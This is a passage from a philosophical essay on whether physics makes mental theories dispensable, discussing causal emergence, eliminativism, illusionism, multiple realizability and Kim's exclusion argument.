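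Some details of the brain help predict what people will do even after psychologists have measured their intentions. In Falk's study of sunscreen, brain scans improved on predictions from attitudes and intentions alone. In the invented example, a tenth of the patients who meant to go stayed away, and the Martians could presumably have identified them in advance. So the claim that physical detail adds nothing is false in general, though it is plausible for details like the choice of finger or bus route.

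Screening off also works in the other direction. If a patient's complete physical state determines what she intends, anyone who knows that state learns nothing more by being told her intention. Some philosophers argue on similar grounds that physical causes make mental causes redundant.

### Descriptions that are complete at their own level

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, apply the idea of screening off to whole processes. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, and not on what each electron in the transistors is doing. They ask when other systems have a level of this kind. Let X be a detailed description of a system and Z a coarser one that anybody can read off from X. The coarser level is "informationally closed" if

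I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The equation means that knowing the whole detailed past is no better for predicting the coarse future than knowing only the coarse past.

One of their examples is a simple model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability *q*. Suppose there are 40 molecules, 30 of them on the left. The chance that the left chamber loses a molecule at the next step is *q* × 30/40, whichever 30 molecules are there. A full description distinguishes 2⁴⁰ arrangements, about a trillion, while the count of molecules on the left has only 41 possible values. Once the current count is known, the full description doesn't help predict later counts.

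Rosas and colleagues also prove that informational closure is equivalent to what they call causal closure. If a level is closed, someone who wants to control its future needs to know only its present and past, provided the detailed description omits nothing. This can save modellers a lot of work. Under certain conditions, they can forecast how many refugees will reach each camp by simulating the numbers at each location, without following every person.

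Closure alone is a weak condition. A description that puts every state into one group is always closed, because there is nothing left to predict. A description of a part of the system that only produces random noise is also always closed. Rosas and colleagues therefore also compare what the levels compute, and classify both examples as trivial.

Folk psychology is not closed. From a woman's beliefs and desires at breakfast, her friends might predict that she will go to the dentist at three, but a physician with a good enough scanner could improve on their prediction by finding the blood clot that will keep her from going. Folk psychology may be approximately closed for a limited task over a short time. In that case, a psychologist could ignore the neurons with little loss, much as an engineer can ignore individual molecules when heating a room.

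### Can a coarse description do better than a detailed one?

Closure means that the coarse description works as well as the detailed one for the purposes it serves. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has argued that a coarse description can work better. In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel (2016) uses "effective information" to measure how strongly a system's present states control its next ones. An experimenter sets the system to each of its states equally often and observes what happens next. Effective information is the mutual information between these settings and their effects. It is high if different settings reliably lead to different results.

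Take a system with four states, which changes from one moment to the next with these probabilities:

| Present state | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 | Next: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

States 1 to 3 might represent three physical ways of wanting a drink, and state 4 a way of not wanting one. If the experimenter chooses each state a quarter of the time, all four results are equally common, so the result has 2 bits of uncertainty. Someone who knows which state was chosen still faces log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty three times out of four, and none otherwise, which averages 1.19 bits. The effective information is therefore 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

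Merging states 1 to 3 into a single state, "wants a drink", leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself. There is 1 bit of uncertainty about the result, and knowing which state the system was set to removes all of it, so the effective information is 1 bit. This is 0.19 bits more than in the detailed description, a gain Hoel calls "causal emergence". The explanation resembles that of error-correcting codes, which use several signals for the same message so that noise cannot turn one message into another.

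### Where does the extra information come from?

The gain depends on a change in the experiment. When the experimenter sets the two merged states equally often, "wants a drink" gets half the settings, so states 1, 2 and 3 get a sixth each and state 4 gets a half. If the experimenter uses those same proportions for the detailed description, the uncertainty about the result is 1.79 bits, and 0.79 bits remain once the setting is known. The effective information is then exactly 1 bit, the same as for the merged description. In general, merging states can never increase mutual information if the inputs remain the same.

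In a related criticism, Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee objected in 2022 that the equal proportions come from the investigator, not the system, and that averaging over merged states can make an intervention ambiguous. For example, if "upset" covers both anger, which makes a person shout, and grief, which makes the same person silent, then making someone upset has no single effect on their voice. They also found that the order in which an investigator merges states and leaves out a variable can change the result. Dewhurst (2020) argues in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* that the measure supports only epistemic emergence, which concerns what investigators can know.

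Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, took Hoel as claiming that large-scale descriptions contain predictive information that microscopic ones lack. Hoel answered in a blog post, *a primer on causal emergence*, that causal information differs from predictive information. Sales of swimwear in June may predict sales of air conditioners in July, but giving away swimwear wouldn't sell more air conditioners. This is a fair distinction, and it explains why an experimenter should choose the settings instead of only observing them. But it doesn't determine how finely to divide the system before weighting every state equally.

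Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, acknowledges the criticism of the equal proportions and revises the theory. The new version measures how sufficient causes are for their effects, and how necessary. For example, the exact position of every particle in a room is not necessary for a thermostat to read 20°C, since countless other arrangements would give the same reading, but the room's temperature is. One form of the new measure amounts to dividing mutual information by the largest amount possible for that number of states:

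score = mutual information / log₂(number of states)

With equal proportions, this score is 0.81/2 ≈ 0.41 for the detailed description of the four-state system and 1/1 = 1 for the coarse one. The revised measure still finds a gain if the experimenter uses the same proportions for both, so in this respect Hoel has answered the critics. But both descriptions then carry 1 bit, and their scores are 1/2 and 1/1. The coarse description scores higher only because it has fewer states to keep apart, which shows that it is efficient but not that it contains anything the detailed description lacks.

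Hoel also gave up the earlier idea that a single best scale excludes the others. In the new version, neurons, groups of neurons and whole brain regions can each contribute. Hoel concedes that the gain would disappear if every microscopic state led with certainty to its own distinct next state, as it would under deterministic laws that also fix the past. But Hoel argues that only a model of the entire universe could be so complete, and nobody would be outside the universe to intervene.

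*Emergence* (2025), a review, describes a study that applied the original measure to protein networks in over 1,800 species and generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. The review adds that investigators must decide how to merge states before they use the measure. To apply it to beliefs, they would first have to decide which brain states count as the same belief, and at present only psychology, including folk psychology, offers any guide to that.

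### Content, explanation and economy

The Martians need none of the shortcuts described so far. A short description of the bars, a count of molecules and a coarse description with a high score all make prediction much easier for someone with limited time and memory, but none lets that person distinguish two situations that the Martians cannot. Dennett compares predicting that someone will duck when you throw a brick with tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from the eye to the muscles.

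Explanation is harder to classify as a mere convenience. *Two Black Boxes* (Dennett 1992) describes scientists studying two boxes joined by a wire. A red light flashes on the second box when they press button *a* on the first, and a green light flashes when they press button *b*. Each box contains a computer, and the first sends the second long strings of bits that rarely repeat. The scientists can follow any string through the second computer's program and predict which light it will produce, but they cannot find what all the strings that produce a red light have in common.

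The programmers finally tell the scientists that button *a* makes the first computer send a true sentence and button *b* makes it send a false one. The second computer translates the sentence and checks it against its own store of facts. By Gyenis's definition, the scientists' theory of the circuits had already made talk of truth dispensable, because every difference in colour came with a difference in bits. The scientists could predict every instance of the regularity, but they did not know why it held.

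Screening off implies that the Martians' loss is of the same kind. They can calculate that the market would have reacted the same way if the order had been placed with a different finger, and they can do the same for any other variation. But they cannot explain why all these cases turn out alike until they group them as orders for 500 shares. They might invent a complicated physical term that covers exactly those cases, but they would then have the concept of an order under another name, just as Chomsky thought Skinner had kept the concept of wanting under another name.

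Whether any empirical content is lost depends on how much of physics the Martians keep. The laws of physics allow a species that stands still when bricks fly towards it, but psychologists predict that people will usually duck. The economists define a theory's content as what it excludes, so this prediction is content that the laws of physics lack. The Martians can still make the prediction because they also know how human nerves and muscles are arranged. Physicists without this detailed knowledge would lose it if they gave up psychology.

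## If mental theories are dispensable, do mental states exist?

Eliminativists argue in two different ways. Some think that folk psychology is false and that beliefs, like the demons once thought to possess people, do not exist. Others think that once we can describe everything people do in physical terms, we no longer need folk psychology, and so have no reason to think that beliefs and pains exist. Only the second argument starts from dispensability, and it is hard to reconcile with the first.

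### Is folk psychology false?

The philosopher Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argues first that folk psychology is a theory, with laws built like those of physics. Here are one of Newton's laws and one of everyone's:

∀x ∀m ∀f [(x has mass m ∧ x suffers net force f) → x accelerates at f/m]

∀x ∀p [(x hopes that p ∧ x discovers that p) → x is pleased that p]

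In the physical law, m and f stand for numbers, while in the psychological law, p stands for a proposition, such as "the train is on time". Physicists use arithmetic to work out an acceleration, and ordinary people use logic to work out what someone will conclude from their beliefs. If folk psychology is a theory of this kind, it could be wrong about nearly everything, and Churchland gives three reasons to suspect that it is.

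One argument against folk psychology is that it explains so little. It hardly helps us understand why people sleep, what goes wrong in mental illness or how a fielder catches a ball on the run. It has particular trouble with learning, which it treats as storing and combining beliefs. Infants must learn how to do that, and they cannot learn it by storing and combining beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Terence Horgan and James Woodward answered in 1985 that a theory can be incomplete without being false. Newton's theory of gravity does not cover magnetism, but that is no reason to reject it. The point about infants is harder to dismiss, but it shows at most that some learning happens without beliefs, not that adults have none.

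Churchland also complains that folk psychology has stagnated. People no longer explain the wind and the sea by attributing moods to them, but they still explain one another by beliefs and desires, and do it hardly better than Sophocles did. Horgan and Woodward reply that folk psychology has inspired productive research in scientific psychology. Gligorov (2007), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Distinction between Common Sense and Science*, adds that common sense keeps absorbing scientific ideas, so no clear line separates it from science. Blaming a friend's temper on low blood sugar is one example. A theory's age is also little evidence for or against it, since arithmetic and astrology are both ancient.

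Churchland objects most strongly to folk psychology's isolation from the sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience fit together into one account of the human animal, and beliefs and desires have no obvious place in it. Functionalists answer that folk psychology describes how our inner states are organized, whatever those states are made of, so we shouldn't expect it to match neuroscience term by term. Churchland replies with a parody. Alchemists thought that metals shine and melt because a spirit called "mercury" animates them. A clever alchemist could have said that being "ensouled by mercury" is just a functional state, such as a tendency to shine and to melt when heated, and that chemists could never refute the theory because they study only what metals are made of.

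The parody shows that a theory can't escape criticism merely by being abstract. But alchemy's categories also grouped together substances that behave differently. To show the same of belief, an eliminativist would need evidence that people who share a belief have little else in common that helps predict what they do. The studies in which intentions predicted behaviour are evidence against this. Churchland cautiously concludes that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination, and the evidence so far supports no stronger claim.

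Daniel Dennett made a narrower case about pain in 1978. Some patients on morphine report that they are still in excruciating pain but that it is not unpleasant. Dennett argued that the ordinary idea of pain includes both that pain is awful and that nobody can be mistaken about being in it, and that these patients show the two claims cannot both be true. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as unpleasant, which implies that the patients are using the wrong word and so in effect gives up the second claim. That seems reasonable, since people who learned that whales are not fish did not conclude that there were no whales.

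### A network with no separate beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, describe more exactly which discoveries in neuroscience would count against beliefs. They begin with three assumptions of folk psychology: beliefs have meanings, cause behaviour, and are separate from one another. Henry, for example, can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice may want to send e-mail and to see her research assistant, and either desire could take her to the office. We assume that there is a fact about which desire took her there on a given day.

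They then built a small artificial neural network that does not work like this. It had 16 input units, 4 "hidden" units in the middle and 1 output unit, and they trained it to classify sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. Everything it learned was stored in 73 numbers: 68 connection strengths and 5 "biases" that raise or lower a unit's activity. It also generalized to new sentences, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

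No part of the network stands for any one sentence, because nearly every number contributes to every answer. When Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network on the same sentences plus one more, its numbers differed from the first network's throughout, rather than staying the same with one entry added. If human memory works this way, they argued, nothing in the head is a belief as folk psychology conceives it. They said it was too early to tell whether it does.

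Critics have disputed the step from the network to the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel found ways to identify which stored information was causally active in such networks, and that Dennett and John Heil denied that folk psychology requires separate inner items at all. Two networks that both classify "Dogs have fur" as true share something even if their numbers don't match, because anyone can use what they share to predict their answers. The network does threaten the assumption that one of Alice's desires caused her action while the other played no part. We might have to give up that assumption, but it would be a much bigger step to say that Alice never wanted anything.

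Stephen Stich argued in 1983 that scientific psychologists should stop sorting mental states by what they are about. That way of sorting is vague, and it breaks down for very young children and some people with mental illnesses. But Stich saw that this would not make beliefs unreal, just as chairs are real even though scientists have no use for the category.

### Is folk psychology idle?

W.V.O. Quine had a different reason for doing without mental states. He objected that folk psychology adds nothing, not that it is mistaken. "The bodily states exist anyway," he wrote in 1960; "why add the others?" He thought talk of belief was useful in everyday life but left it out of the austere vocabulary in which he wanted to describe reality.

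Gyenis's thesis seems to give this complaint a precise form:

1. Physics registers every observable difference that mental theories register.
2. So mental theories are empirically dispensable.
3. We should believe only in what an indispensable theory posits.
4. Only mental theories posit beliefs and pains.
5. So we should not believe in beliefs and pains.

Steps 1 and 2 are Gyenis's, but Gyenis does not assert step 3, the premise people tend to leave out when they move from "we could do without psychology" to "there are no beliefs". Gyenis even doubts that anyone can yet tell from a theory of physics what exists, because quantum mechanics has so many interpretations. Occam's Contrastive Razor does not supply the premise either, because it applies only to supposed differences between two situations.

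Step 3 also conflicts with the way many philosophers who defer to science decide what exists. In *Weak Physicalism and Special Science Ontology*, Ladyman holds that people who take science at face value should accept whatever the special sciences posit. On that view, biologists' evidence for cells is reason enough to believe in cells, whether or not physicists could do without the word. And if a description of either the electrical or the thermal conductivity of metals makes the other dispensable, Step 3 would imply that neither exists.

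### Temperature and epicycles

Temperature is a counterexample to step 3, because it is real although thermodynamics is dispensable. Ptolemy's astronomy is also dispensable, but nobody believes that epicycles exist. So something other than dispensability must distinguish temperature from epicycles.

Perhaps it is truth. Ptolemy's theory was false, and we don't believe in the posits of false theories. But as Wright (2000), in *Eliminativist Undercurrents in the New Wave Model of Psychoneural Reduction*, notes, no real gas exactly obeys the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature. And Ptolemy's theory was also a theory of the planets. It was badly wrong about them, but as Ramsey and colleagues remark, it would be a joke to say that Copernicus and Galileo had shown that Ptolemy's planets do not exist. One false theory can contain both a posit that survives and one that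 does not:

| Posit | Is the old theory dispensable? | Is it exactly true? | Does anything in the new theory match the posit? | Do we still believe in it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in the ideal gas law | Yes | No | Yes, the average energy of moving molecules | Yes |
| Ptolemy's planets | Yes | No | Yes, the planets | Yes |
| Epicycles | Yes | No | No | No |
| Caloric | Yes | No | No | No |

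Only the column about matching agrees with what we believe. A defender of the argument from idleness can accept this and reply that temperature was never an exception, because statistical mechanics also posits it under another description. Temperature then fails step 4, not step 3. But the same may be true of pain. If pain is a state of the brain, physics already posits it, and the argument from idleness does not apply to it. The argument works only if nothing physical matches pain, and anyone who has shown that has nearly shown that folk psychology is false.

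How close does a match have to be? Epicycles make a less simple case than the table suggests. Measure all positions from the Sun, and the position of Mars as we see it from the Earth is

position of Mars − position of the Earth

If both orbits were perfect circles, this would be one circular motion that takes 687 days combined with another that takes a year. Ptolemy's model of Mars has the same form, and its epicycle corresponds to the Earth's orbit round the Sun. Astronomers could have said that the epicycle was real and was the Earth's orbit, but they didn't, because an epicycle was supposed to be a circle that Mars itself travels on, and Mars doesn't travel on such a circle.

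That decision was sensible, but no rule required it. Ramsey and colleagues admit that philosophers of science have no general account of when a new theory eliminates what the old one posited and when it only corrects the old description, so each case is a "judgment call". Stich later drew the more sceptical conclusion that if nothing settles how wrong a theory can be before its terms refer to nothing, the question whether beliefs exist may have no clear answer. That is awkward for both eliminativists and their opponents. Lewis's account of mental terms, built on Ramsey sentences, leaves the same question open, because it lets a term refer to whatever comes close enough to playing its role.

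This may exaggerate the difficulty. Many cases, including demons and planets, are clear, and some of the unclear ones call for a mixed verdict. Revisionary materialists expect neuroscientists to keep some mental categories and alter or drop others. Paul Griffiths, for instance, argues that "emotion" covers at least three different kinds of things: quick, automatic reactions such as fear; more thoughtful states such as jealousy; and states that depend heavily on social custom. If he is right, psychologists could drop the general category without denying that people get jealous.

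### Why the two charges conflict

On Gyenis's definition, a completely false theory is trivially dispensable. If none of its descriptions fits any situation, it cannot separate one situation from another, so any theory can replace it, not just physics. An eliminativist who hopes to combine both arguments therefore gains little by adding that folk psychology is idle if it is already completely false.

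The claim that physics makes psychology dispensable is interesting only because psychology can distinguish between situations. It distinguishes the patient who will say "yes" from the one who will say "no", and people who will probably keep an appointment from people who probably won't. By step 1, each of these successes corresponds to some physical difference, so the more successes psychology has, the more physical differences there are for its terms to pick out.

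Mental terms may still fail to refer to anything, even if psychology uses them to draw real distinctions. Ptolemaic astronomers also registered real differences in the planets' apparent motion, but their epicycles did not exist. An eliminativist who grants that psychology draws real distinctions must still explain how it does so if there are no beliefs. The Earth's motion explains how astronomers could do this with epicycles, but nobody has yet given a similar explanation for belief.

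### Success, common sense and practice

Jerry Fodor and other defenders of folk psychology argue that the best explanation of our success in predicting one another is that people really do have beliefs and desires, roughly as we suppose. Churchland grants that the success is remarkable but suspects that we exaggerate it by applying the theory where it works and adjusting our interpretations to fit. People were also impressed by theories of phlogiston and vital spirits, which turned out not to exist. But the studies of intention left little room for reinterpretation, because psychologists recorded what people intended before they acted.

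The philosopher Lycan has a shorter answer, adapted from G.E. Moore's reply to philosophers who denied that material objects exist. Moore pointed out that he had hands. A valid argument from premises P₁ to Pₙ to the conclusion C shows only that these cannot all be true together:

P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ, not-C

If the premises of an argument for eliminativism conflict with a common-sense claim about someone's mental states, we have to reject either a premise or the claim, and we should reject whichever is least plausible. Lycan's example of such a claim is that Granny wants a beer and believes there is one under the sofa. Every argument for eliminativism, however much neuroscience it contains, needs at least one philosophical premise to get from the science to the conclusion that nobody has ever wanted anything. Lycan thinks it very unlikely that any such premise could be more plausible than the claim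 that Granny wants a beer.

Lycan's reply seems decisive against the argument from idleness. The philosophical premise of that argument is step 3, and nobody has better grounds for believing it than for believing that Granny wants a beer. The reply is less secure against the kind of evidence Churchland hopes for. Everyone once thought it obvious that the ground was not moving, and Lycan agrees that science can overturn common sense. He denies only that philosophy can. But the line between science and philosophy is not sharp. If neuroscientists could predict in detail what Granny will do and found nothing in her that resembled a desire for beer, someone would still have to judge how close a resemblance is needed. That judgment would be philosophical, though perhaps very modest.

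In *Mental Attitudes and Common Sense Psychology*, Bogdan questions whether folk psychology is a theory and treats it instead as a practice, like driving. Drivers have ideas about braking and wet roads, but they use them to handle cars, not to explain how cars work. Bogdan does not infer that beliefs are useful fictions, arguing that a practice can succeed systematically only if the ideas that guide it capture real properties of the things it deals with. A cat, for example, could not catch mice without some grasp of how they behave.

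This is right as far as it goes, but success in a practice shows only that its ideas track something, not that the thing is as people picture it. Sailors found their way for centuries by treating the stars as points on a great sphere that turns round the Earth, and navigators still learn the method. The sphere captures the directions in which the stars appear at different times and places, even though it doesn't exist. For the same reason, it hardly matters to the eliminativist whether folk psychology is a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that cherubs belong to no theory and that this is no reason to think they might exist. An eliminativist needs to claim only that our idea of belief sets certain requirements and that nothing comes close to meeting them.

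### Does eliminativism refute itself?

Many people first object to eliminativism that nobody can believe it. If eliminativists assert that there are no beliefs, they must believe what they assert, so there is at least one belief. C.D. Broad made a similar objection in 1925, arguing that even a person who wrongly thinks there are minds is making a misjudgment, which is a mental state.

Paul Churchland answers the charge of self-refutation with an example from Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, people thought that a "vital spirit" distinguished the living from the dead. Someone who denied that vital spirit existed could have been told that, if so, they had none and must be dead, and since the dead assert nothing, their denial refuted itself. This reply assumes that life requires vital spirit, which is the point in dispute. Likewise, the charge of self-refutation assumes that assertion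 requires belief. Lycan, who opposes eliminativism, calls the charge hopeless.

Paul Boghossian gives a subtler version of the charge that eliminativism is incoherent. The arguments that nothing in the head is about anything seem to show that no sentence is about anything either, and then no sentence is true or false. But eliminativists want to call folk psychology false. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey reply that eliminativists could develop an account of language that does without truth conditions. They think the need for such an account makes eliminativism implausible but not incoherent.

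That seems a fair verdict. Biologists can now explain what living things do without mentioning vital spirit, but eliminativists have no comparable explanation of what people do when they assert something. Churchland offers only speculation about the future. Some 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the brain. Even at one bit per fibre per second, they carry at least 400,000 times as much information as spoken English, which carries fewer than 500 bits a second. Churchland suggests that if engineers could join two people's brains by a similar link, the pair might learn to cooperate without sentences, and in time libraries might hold recordings of neural activity instead of books. That may be right, but Churchland made the case in 1981 in English sentences, and eliminativists still need to explain those.

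### Is consciousness an illusion?

While most eliminativists of the 1980s denied that beliefs exist, Keith Frankish denies that experiences have felt qualities, which philosophers call phenomenal properties. When someone looks at a lawn, a brain state responds to the green light. Frankish thinks introspection misrepresents that state as having an inner greenness, much as a straight stick looks bent in water. On this view, which he calls "illusionism", brain states and the features of them that introspection detects are real, but phenomenal properties are not.

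An illusionist can argue from something like dispensability:

1. Processes in the brain explain why people judge that their experiences have phenomenal properties.
2. The same processes would lead to the same judgments if nothing had such properties.
3. So the judgments are no evidence that anything has them.

Step 1 requires more than Gyenis's thesis provides. Physics can distinguish "it looks green" from "it looks red" without explaining why anyone thinks there is an inner greenness, and neuroscientists do not yet have that explanation. Step 2 faces the same problem that the argument from idleness faced with temperature. If the felt quality is a brain process, that process could not occur without it, just as molecules could not move as they do in a hot gas without the gas having a temperature. The argument therefore has force only against people who think that felt qualities are something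 in addition to the brain. Many of them will answer that they are directly aware of their experiences and do not infer them from their own judgments.

John Searle stated the standard objection to such views when he wrote that, with consciousness, "the existence of the appearance is the reality." A stick can look bent without being bent, but if it seems to you that you are in agony, that seems to be enough for you to be in agony. Frankish replies that this confuses having an experience with representing oneself as having it. He claims that we can misrepresent ourselves as having a greenish experience when we are not having one.

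Frankish can accept that the woman who touched the hot pan was in a bad state. Illusionists agree that the burn put her in a state that made her pull back her hand, cry out and want it to stop, but they deny that this state had the intrinsic awfulness she seemed to find in it. If they are right, whether she was in pain depends on how much of the ordinary idea of pain a state has to fit to count as pain, and the same question arose with epicycles.

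Illusionism is hard to combine with Churchland's view. To suffer an illusion is to represent something as other than it is, so illusionists need states that are about something. Many arguments against the existence of beliefs are arguments against such states. Anyone who wants to eliminate both beliefs and felt qualities must explain what an illusion is without appealing to how things seem to anyone.

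## Can a non-reductive physicalist accept that mental theories are dispensable?

Many physicalists want to keep beliefs and pains without identifying them with states of the brain. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, describe this position as a package of three claims:

- Mental properties are not identical with physical ones, because things that differ physically can share them.
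- Nothing can differ mentally without also differing physically.
- Mental properties have causes and effects.

Anyone who holds that people cannot differ mentally without differing physically has almost accepted that mental theories are dispensable. That view doesn't quite imply dispensability, because today's physics may have missed some physical property on which minds depend, and psychology would then be indispensable until physicists found it. But a non-reductive physicalist cannot claim that people could differ mentally with no physical difference at all, since that would be dualism. The case for keeping mental theories therefore needs a basis other than extra empirical content.

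### Kinds that cut across physics

Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, uses this as an example of reduction at its simplest. Chemists identify baking soda with NaHCO₃, the sour taste with hydrogen ions and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide. They can then derive the cooks' law:

NaHCO₃ + H⁺ → Na⁺ + H₂O + CO₂

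Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, argued that psychology and economics will probably never reduce to physics in this way. To reduce the law that S₁ brings about S₂, scientists would need two bridge laws and a physical law:

S₁ ↔ P₁

S₂ ↔ P₂

P₁ → P₂

P₁ and P₂ must be physical kinds, which for Fodor means roughly that they appear in the laws of physics. Many true descriptions do not pick out kinds. For example, a lot of things have travelled to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no science has a law about them.

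Fodor's main example is Gresham's law, the economic rule that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend the poorer coin and hoard the better one. Fodor granted that every payment is a physical event and falls under physical laws. But people have paid with wampum, dollar bills and cheques. A physical description that covered all these payments would be a long list joined by "or", and no law of physics contains such a list. The description would also have to cover every currency people could have used, because laws hold for possible cases as well as actual ones. Fodor thought it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if some physical kind matched "payment" exactly.

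Token physicalism, as Fodor calls it, is the view that every event in the special sciences is a physical event. It does not imply that every kind of event is a physical kind. The subtitle of Fodor's article, "The Disunity of Science as a Working Hypothesis", reverses the title of Oppenheim and Putnam's paper on the six levels of science.

Fodor expected psychology to resemble economics, since nervous systems may achieve the same psychological end in different ways, and a computer might share our psychology without having any neurons. This physical variety would also explain why psychological laws have exceptions. For example, a man who wants a drink and believes there is water in the tap may faint on the way to it. His desire is some physical state, but in his case no physical law connects that state with going to the tap, so the psychological law fails without any physical law failing.

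Hilary Putnam made a related point in 1975 with a peg and a board. The board has a square hole one inch across and a round hole one inch in diameter, and the peg is a cube with sides of 15/16 of an inch. The peg goes through the square hole but not the round one, because its diagonal is too long:

(15/16) × √2 ≈ 1.33 inches

Someone could instead calculate the paths of all the particles in the peg and find that no possible path takes the peg through the round hole. That calculation would cover only this peg and this board, whereas the geometrical explanation covers any rigid peg and board of the same shape, whether wood or steel. Putnam doubted that the calculation explained anything. However, shape and rigidity are physical properties, so the example shows that a good explanation can leave out the particles, but not that it has to use kinds that physics doesn't use.

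### Many physical states, one mental state

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* illustrates the idea with brain states in mammals, electronic states in computers and "green slime states" in extraterrestrials, all of which might realize pain. This may look like trouble for the claim that physics makes psychology dispensable, but the two fit together easily. Suppose four rooms each contain one creature:

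| Room | Creature | Physical state | Mental state |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Woman | Human state A | Pain |
| R2 | Lizard | Reptile state B | Pain |
| R3 | Martian | Martian state C | Pain |
| R4 | Another woman | Human state D | No pain |

Physics sorts the rooms as {R1}, {R2}, {R3}, {R4}, and psychology sorts them as {R1,R2,R3}, {R4}. Each physical group lies inside a psychological group, so physics makes psychology dispensable. In other words, there is a rule *f* such that

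mental state = *f*(physical state)

Dispensability requires that the rule give only one answer for each physical state. Multiple realization doesn't violate this requirement, because it means that the rule gives the same answer for several different physical states. A counterexample would be a single physical state that goes with pain in one case but not in another.

But physics can draw finer distinctions than a mental theory without mental states being multiply realized. Even if pain were the same brain process in every creature, physics would still distinguish two women in pain who differed in height. The dispensability of mental theories is therefore no evidence for non-reductive physicalism, and it is equally compatible with Smart's view that sensations are brain processes.

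Gyenis defends the compatibility differently, using computers. As a formal concept, a computer is a mathematical object such as a Turing machine. As an empirical concept, it is a part of the world that some physical theory adequately describes as a computer. Several current theories can describe a laptop. Gyenis also imagines a computer whose moving parts are planets, which only general relativity could describe, and a tiny one made from a few atoms, which only quantum mechanics could describe. These theories share the formal concept of a computer, but no accepted theory describes both machines. If we use current physics to classify physical things, the two machines belong to different kinds. Computer science can still be dispensable, because each pair of regions has to be separated by only one accepted theory, which can differ from pair to pair.

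Gyenis admits that this is multiple realization only in an "exotic sense". Philosophers usually have in mind humans and octopuses, or humans and electronic computers. Quantum mechanics applies to all of these, and they count as different realizers because they work differently, not because physicists lack a theory that covers them all. A theory of quantum gravity might describe both of Gyenis's computers, but human and octopus brains would still work differently. For the usual kind of multiple realization, the table of four rooms gives a simpler and more convincing argument.

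### Is pain like jade?

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepts for the sake of argument that mental states have many realizers, but argues that this threatens psychology instead of protecting it. What people call jade is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose geologists have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, but then discover that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and none that nephrite is. "Jade is green" turns out to be two laws joined together, not one law about a single kind. Kim argues that pain may be similar:

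1. A generalization is a law only if its observed instances give us reason to expect the same of new ones.
2. Observing one group of things tells us what to expect of another group only if the two are alike in relevant ways.
3. What a mental state does depends on the physical state that realizes it.
4. The physical states that realize pain in different species are very unlike one another.
5. So what we learn about pain in one species gives us little reason to expect the same in another.
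6. So there are no general laws about pain, and no single science of it.

Psychologists might find, for example, that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. If this is true because of how human brains are wired, it gives us no reason to expect the same of Martians. Kim still distinguishes psychology from astrology, because psychological states have a physical basis and astrological influences don't. He expects psychology to divide into theories of human pain, reptilian pain and so on, each reducible to the physiology of its own species. People could still use the word "pain" for every species, but it would not name a single property in nature.

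Fodor argued in 1974 that a long list of physical states is not a kind, even if each state on it is. Sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates and friction produces heat, but there is no law that sunlight-or-friction produces carbohydrates-or-heat. Kim replies that if creatures are in pain exactly when they are in one of the states on such a list, it is hard to see why pain should be a kind when the list is not.

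Fodor answered in 1997 that this was a question for scientists. Jade is just jadeite or nephrite, whereas pain might support generalizations that hold however it is realized. Fodor thought the success of the special sciences showed that such generalizations exist, but admitted he had no idea why they do. Loewer's *Why is there anything except physics?* (2009) takes its title from Fodor's question. In *Emergence Unscathed*, McClamrock also denies that multiple realization would disqualify psychological kinds from science.

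Some evidence on the question comes from octopuses. In 2021 the biologist Robyn Crook reported injecting octopuses with dilute acid in one arm and then confining them in a chamber they had previously preferred. They later avoided that chamber, and they came to prefer one where they had received a local anaesthetic. Researchers already knew that rats and mice in pain behave this way. The last common ancestor of octopuses and mammals lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple brain, so their brains evolved almost independently. A generalization about pain in mammals therefore also held for a brain with a largely separate evolutionary history.

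Kim could answer that octopus nerves are not so different, since the anaesthetic works in both cases by blocking sodium channels. But then the realizers of pain are alike in a relevant way, and the fourth step of the argument fails. Either way, pain supports at least this generalization. Natural selection may explain why, because animals that fail to avoid injury tend to leave fewer descendants, however their nerves work. Still, one successful generalization is not a general theory of pain, and Kim may be right about many other generalizations.

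### Does the brain leave the mind anything to do?

Kim's other challenge concerns causes. List and Menzies set out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that an intention causes a movement.
2. If physics is complete, some physical state is sufficient for that movement.
3. This physical state is presumably the brain state on which the intention depends.
4. If one state is sufficient for an effect, nothing distinct that depends on that state can also cause the effect.
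5. So the intention does not cause the movement after all.

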